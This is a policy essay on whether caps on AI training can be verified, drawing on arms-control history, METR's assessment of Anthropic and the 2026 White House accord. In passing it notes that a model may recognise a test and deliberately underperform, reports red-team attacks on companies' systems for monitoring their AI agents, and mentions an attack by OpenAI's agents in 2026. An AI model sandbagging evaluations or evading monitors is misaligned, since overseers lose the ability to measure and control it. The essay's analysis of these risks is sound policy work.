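Once inspectors know about a data centre, they need to find out what its chips have calculated. Chips with the right security features could keep a log for inspectors to analyse confidentially. This would give inspectors the fullest view of the chips' work, but a rival might suspect the manufacturer of tampering with the chips. Baker and colleagues say that confirming a finished chip matches its published design is an unsolved problem.

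Inspectors could instead attach recording devices to the cables between chips, which exchange data constantly during training. They could add these devices to existing data centres, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware.

A third method is to repeat part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds. Inspectors take one copy and the data used next, rerun that part of the training on computers they trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. They can also use power meters to roughly estimate the total calculations done in the data centre, which should match the runs the developer has declared.

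Both parts of this method have weaknesses. If a data centre can perform 10²⁷ operations a year and the meters are accurate to within 10 per cent, a secret run of 10²⁶ operations could go undetected. A cheater might also write code or choose data to fool the rerun, and researchers still need to develop tests that would catch this. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get round every equipment-based method until there is much more research.

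### The finished model

Outside testing of finished models is already common. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release and published the results in June and September 2026, respectively. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally and read the models' written reasoning.

To enforce a cap, an inspector would also have to confirm that the model on the test computer was the one the developer had trained, not a weaker version. The result would depend on the test conditions too, since many models do better with more computing power to work through a problem. Unlike a warship or a bomb, a model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and evaluators cannot reliably rule this out.

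### Research inside the company

No satellite could show whether researchers had waited 90 days before using a new model, as Amodei proposes, or had kept to Dean and Larsen's 15 per cent limit on research computing. Whistleblowers and interviews are the most promising methods, and neither needs new technology. But their success depends on how many people know about a breach, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. A government that was cheating might also try to silence whistleblowers and interviewees.

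Companies could publish figures for outsiders to audit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic says outside evaluators will monitor such figures. Enforcing Dean and Larsen's cap would require the figures on computing power.

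Some evaluators already work inside the companies. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It said Anthropic could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help criminals and some, "like compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. An inspector would need this commercially sensitive information to enforce a cap on training compute.

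### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone has come to inspecting an AI developer's research. METR, which had no cap to enforce, wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's estimate for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and data on training methods and computing power, but it could refuse individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

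METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so an inspector who watched only training compute could have missed the acceleration.

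Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they relied on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust METR on much of the argument for them.

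Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Dean and Larsen's cap would need that sort of check.

The access was still useful. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. According to Brinsa, in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration. The difference was small, but nobody outside the company could have found it from the public report alone.

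METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions.

A company close to a cap would have more reason than Anthropic had here to keep out a critical inspector, so a cap would probably need to give inspectors a legal right of entry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could get lawmakers the full assessment without the company's permission.

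### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord asks for. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of the board oversee the results.

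The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under it. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

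None of the four layers limits how capable a model may be. An auditor could find that a company's controls were working well while its models improved as fast as ever. But the accord commits the main American developers to letting outsiders in, and Anthropic mentioned that pledge when it announced METR's new access.

### Three inspections or seven?

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, begins with the test-ban talks of early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors would therefore visit the sites of ambiguous tremors, but they might also use the visits to spy.

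If one of 50 doubtful tremors in a year were a secret test, inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. Choosing the most suspicious sites would improve their chances, but no calculation could show what chance was good enough. Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, says each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, so agreeing on five visits might not have saved the talks. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

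Daley draws three warnings from arms control, starting from Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspections can expose secrets. Someone checking the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can bring its chips together, or how a laboratory organises its most valuable work. METR's experience supports this, because the evidence it found most useful was largely what Anthropic thought would help competitors. Anthropic still showed METR that evidence. A company may trust an inspector it has chosen, but a government has less reason to trust one sent by a rival.

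Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially if a rival combined the reports with satellite images and hiring records. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

Nuclear testing is a partial counterexample. Seismologists greatly improved their estimates of Soviet yields by combining several kinds of wave, without needing to see a weapon's design. Data centres are harder to monitor safely because the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. The danger also depends on the method, since a power meter reveals much less than a device that records the traffic between chips.

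His last warning is that politicians decide how much checking is enough, and opponents of an agreement can always ask for more. The 150-kiloton cap is good evidence for this, since Reagan's officials objected to the same uncertainty that Nixon's officials had accepted.

Daley fears that the three problems will make one another worse. A country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rivals then demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Something similar happened with the testing cap, but the cycle ended once Soviet secrecy had eased and the two governments had agreed on new rules.

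### Checks between the United States and China

Daley applies his warnings to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set size and let a joint body monitor it. That body would compare reports of chip use with lists of known chips, and ask for access if they did not match. The agreement would be weaker than a cap because it would not limit the size of a declared run. Even so, Daley thinks a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

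Both governments would have to be satisfied with the equipment used for such an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides examine the monitoring devices together and analyse the results on small groups of computers that both can guard. They are wary of hardware that can also enforce the rules, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement. Without that safeguard, China might fear that the United States could switch off Chinese data centres during a crisis.

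To protect trade secrets, Daley wants the inspected side to be able to verify what a monitor has collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow tasks, but he says it is still conjecture whether their methods would work against a hostile state.

Inspectors also become targets for spies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, but it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An international inspectorate holding American and Chinese secrets would attract more capable attackers.

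Checks would also have to be fast, because a developer can copy a model as soon as training ends. Iran's nuclear deal allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a site, but a company with 30,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in about a day. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training and a quick way to challenge a suspicious run.

Daley also wants the two countries to start testing equipment before they negotiate, perhaps through separate national trials or unofficial exchanges. An international group of seismologists did this for the complete nuclear test ban, developing and trying out ideas that later went into its monitoring system. That took two decades, which he considers far too long for AI.

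## How far do the precedents apply to AI?

People who disagree about capping AI often cite the same treaties. They differ over whether rivals can hold each other to a limit and whether AI is similar enough to warships or bombs for the history to be useful.

### Three views of the precedents

Supporters of an AI treaty argue that rivals have restrained dangerous technologies before and could do so again. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop work towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains MIRI's draft treaty. They admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree, but expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. They would build up to a full halt in stages, because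 arms control has usually developed that way.

Opponents reply that caps restrain honest countries and reward cheats. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China has two reasons to want AI arms control. American law would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed America. They see the same pattern in Germany's response to the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet arms control. Instead of a mutual cap, they would limit China alone by denying it chips, software and skilled workers while America moves as fast as it can.

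Their history is selective. They themselves say that the other powers knew Germany was violating the Versailles treaty and lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have helped. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons, but it seems to have kept close to the 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests, which foreign seismometers could check. The United States, despite its respect for law, stretched the terms of the naval treaty for two aircraft carriers. Whether a country cheats seems to depend on what its rivals can detect and will punish, as well as on its legal system.

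A third group thinks the comparisons are misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the critics' objections. The critics argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that companies do much of the research, that it changes quickly, and that experts disagree about its risks.

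Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the analogy useful, partly for its warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a post-war American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI cap that froze the American lead could fail for the same reason, which is the opposite of what Dodge and Hochberg fear.

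Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none was a perfect match. If AI turns out to be dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can track, he would look to nuclear rules. If it is dangerous but cheap, he would look to the rules for genetic engineering. McNamara (2024) also takes a middle position, concluding in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that arms control analogies have "some value".

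### Better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

A fixed cap on training compute would allow better models each year, because algorithms and data improve. The nuclear testing cap had a milder version of this problem, since a more accurate missile could destroy its target with a smaller warhead. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) supports an agreement but says that a limit on training compute would not by itself pause AI.

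Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Their draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most the treaty allows for one model. After three years of progress at that rate, someone could secretly use the same chips to train an equally capable model in about ten weeks. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the computation needed. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought as much improvement as about two years of ordinary progress.

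This weakens the case for capping compute alone and strengthens the case for also restricting research, as Scher and colleagues propose. They think inspectors could check compliance with the research restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The closest precedent for restricting research by consent is the moratorium on recombinant DNA. Vermeer thinks it worked because a fairly small community agreed on a narrow set of safety risks. AI researchers have no such agreement. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on large AI experiments in 2023, even many of its signatories ignored it. Secrecy would not reliably contain new ideas either. Hatz cites Ord's finding that Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security.

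Developers could also put more effort into whatever a cap left out, as navies did when they turned from battleships to cruisers. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push developers towards reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

### Nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists

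Gain-of-function research is the closest precedent here, because virologists face the same uncertainty about an altered virus. AI developers have slightly more warning. Kaplan says they can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but they cannot tell from a general forecast which dangerous abilities will appear.

The nuclear testing treaties excused occasional slight breaches, and a test that accidentally went a little above 150 kilotons did no lasting harm. An accidental breach of an AI cap might do lasting harm, because the dangerous model would then exist and its developer, or a thief, could use it.

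The uncertainty strengthens the case for a low cap with a wide margin, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a conservative limit. The same uncertainty also makes any particular figure harder to defend, since a low cap prohibits many harmless models.

Finke thinks limits on tested abilities could fit the danger better than a proxy measure such as compute. But nobody has yet defined those abilities in a way that developers couldn't get round. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that experts could confirm independently. Researchers have no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

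### Anyone can copy a finished model

UN inspectors could count Iraq's missiles as Iraq destroyed them, but no inspector could be sure that a developer had deleted every copy of a model. The nearest precedent for controlling something so easy to copy is encryption software, which Americans got past export controls by printing the code in books.

Models can spread almost as easily. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that other developers released open equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E within 15 months. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model, but someone leaked it on the website 4chan. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so Lamberth and Scharre think governments have the most control before training is finished.

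Copying therefore weakens a cap that takes effect after training, which strengthens the case for one that takes effect before. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, and that this requires much more intrusive inspection.

Copying also makes a cap hard to lower. The naval powers scrapped battleships in the 1920s to meet their limits. But people all over the world have already downloaded DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which each took four to five times as many operations to train as MIRI's draft would allow. The draft would leave existing models in use, so the cap could stop new models of that size but not remove the old ones.

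### One system for science, commerce and war

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. They find the closest parallel in the decades around 1900, when governments tried to restrict submarines, aircraft and poison gas without restricting the underlying science. The leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938, with modest results. One agreement banned only gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A similar rule for AI would be even easier to evade, because an army could change its software after the inspectors left.

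Dodge and Hochberg make the related objection that an inspector would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief, plan an email fraud and help design a protein in a single day. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, which they edited.) This is a good objection to limiting how people use AI, but it matters less for a cap on training compute, because an inspector can measure a training run without knowing what the model will be used for.

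However, a cap sacrifices more benefits when a technology has broader uses. The limits on satellite receivers have lasted for decades because airliners fly much more slowly than ballistic missiles and so are unaffected. No similar threshold separates civilian from military AI, since companies and hospitals want more capable models just as armies do. The controls on exported computers are a closer match, and officials kept loosening them partly because ordinary businesses needed faster machines. Scher and colleagues would exempt narrow systems such as those that drive cars, but they accept that the world would forgo some benefits. The overlap between civilian and military demand weakens the case for a cap, mainly by making one harder to agree on.

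### Companies as well as states

Fujimoto and Benz cite three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified between AI and nuclear weapons: companies rather than governments are building AI, AI is digital, and it is changing faster.

Recombinant DNA is again the best comparison. Drug companies were free to ignore the American guidelines, yet several asked for approval before growing large cultures. AI companies have also shown some willingness to slow down. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 staff to safety work while it asks Congress for rules.

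Anthropic's delay fits a Cold War idea that McNamara describes, in which one power makes a voluntary concession and keeps pressing the others to match it. He had governments in mind, and thought the European Union was most likely to go first. The delay will be a weak precedent if Anthropic's competitors do not follow.

A government can enforce a legal cap without relying on companies' goodwill, because it can inspect, fine or prosecute a company on its own territory. It cannot do this to a rival state. Dean and Larsen expect companies to look for loopholes in their proposed limit on research computing, but think thorough audits could keep errors to about 6 per cent. The role of companies therefore strengthens the case for a cap within one country, but it does not answer Dodge and Hochberg's objection at the international level, because an American law would not bind a Chinese company.

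### AI that speeds up AI research

No earlier capped technology helped much to design its successor. Iran's enrichment programme is a distant parallel, because each step towards weapons-grade uranium reduced the work needed for the next. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to do its own research might produce far more capable systems within months or a few years. Kaplan, whose company is building such models, writes that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

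This possibility strengthens the case for a cap but also makes one much harder to maintain. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a large enough gain can make cheating worthwhile even if detection is certain, because the cheater might succeed before anyone can respond. Suppose a secret effort costs 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in any period, and the cheater loses 10 if the deal collapses. Cheating is then worthwhile if success would bring a gain of more than 110, and a lead that kept growing by itself could be worth that much.

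The speed of AI development also affects how much notice a treaty should require before a party withdraws. The Washington naval treaty required two years, which made sense when a battleship took years to build. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. Negotiators would also have to work faster. McNamara notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons.

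### Few developers, few chipmakers and large buildings

Three other features make AI easier to cap than many earlier technologies. Few companies can train a frontier model, few can make the chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. The naval treaties had similar advantages, since five powers built nearly all the battleships and nobody could conceal a shipyard. Lamberth and Scharre find that agreements are easier when fewer countries have to join, and two countries dominate AI. They add that chip restrictions can work even if some chips get through, because a cheater needs many.

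Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore want the coalition to press other states to join, with sanctions if necessary.

Dodge and Hochberg agree that Western control of chipmaking is valuable, citing estimates that about half of this advantage will be gone in five to ten years. But they claim that computing power is not open to "inspections or ceilings", which is hard to reconcile with a policy of tracking and restricting chips. Restricting exports is somewhat different from enforcing a mutual cap, since an exporter can refuse a sale at home, while a cap would need inspectors inside China. Still, a government that could track chips well enough to deny them to a rival would have much of the information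 needed to check a cap.

Better algorithms will erode these advantages. When Kaplan disclosed how little computation most recent Claude models needed, backslashN was alarmed, fearing that computer clusters too small for anyone to monitor could soon be dangerous. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 32,500 H100s to train today would need only about 1,200 in three years. The concentrated supply of chips strengthens the case for a cap now, but it will do so less each year.

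### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Research could settle or at least narrow the disputes about how fast algorithms improve, how many chips are unaccounted for, whether tests find a model's dangerous abilities and whether inspectors could catch a breach in time. Nobody can know in advance whether China would cheat, but trials of monitoring equipment would show how easily it could.

Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They compare this with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, but the 10 per cent figure is a disputed estimate.

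Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. They disagree about how far careful work can reduce the danger, which is a question of fact.

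Hiroshima made it easier to agree on the danger from nuclear weapons. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that nobody had described an AI catastrophe in comparable detail, and that a serious incident might create the agreement a moratorium would need. The attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 helped start a public debate about limits, but because it did little damage, people could draw different conclusions from it.

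Dodge and Hochberg are more worried about China gaining the stronger AI. Suppose everyone agreed that a treaty would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent but raise the chance of China secretly taking the lead from 20 to 40 per cent. Dodge and Hochberg would probably refuse to sign it. Scher and colleagues would probably sign, since they already accept that their plan would give up the American lead.
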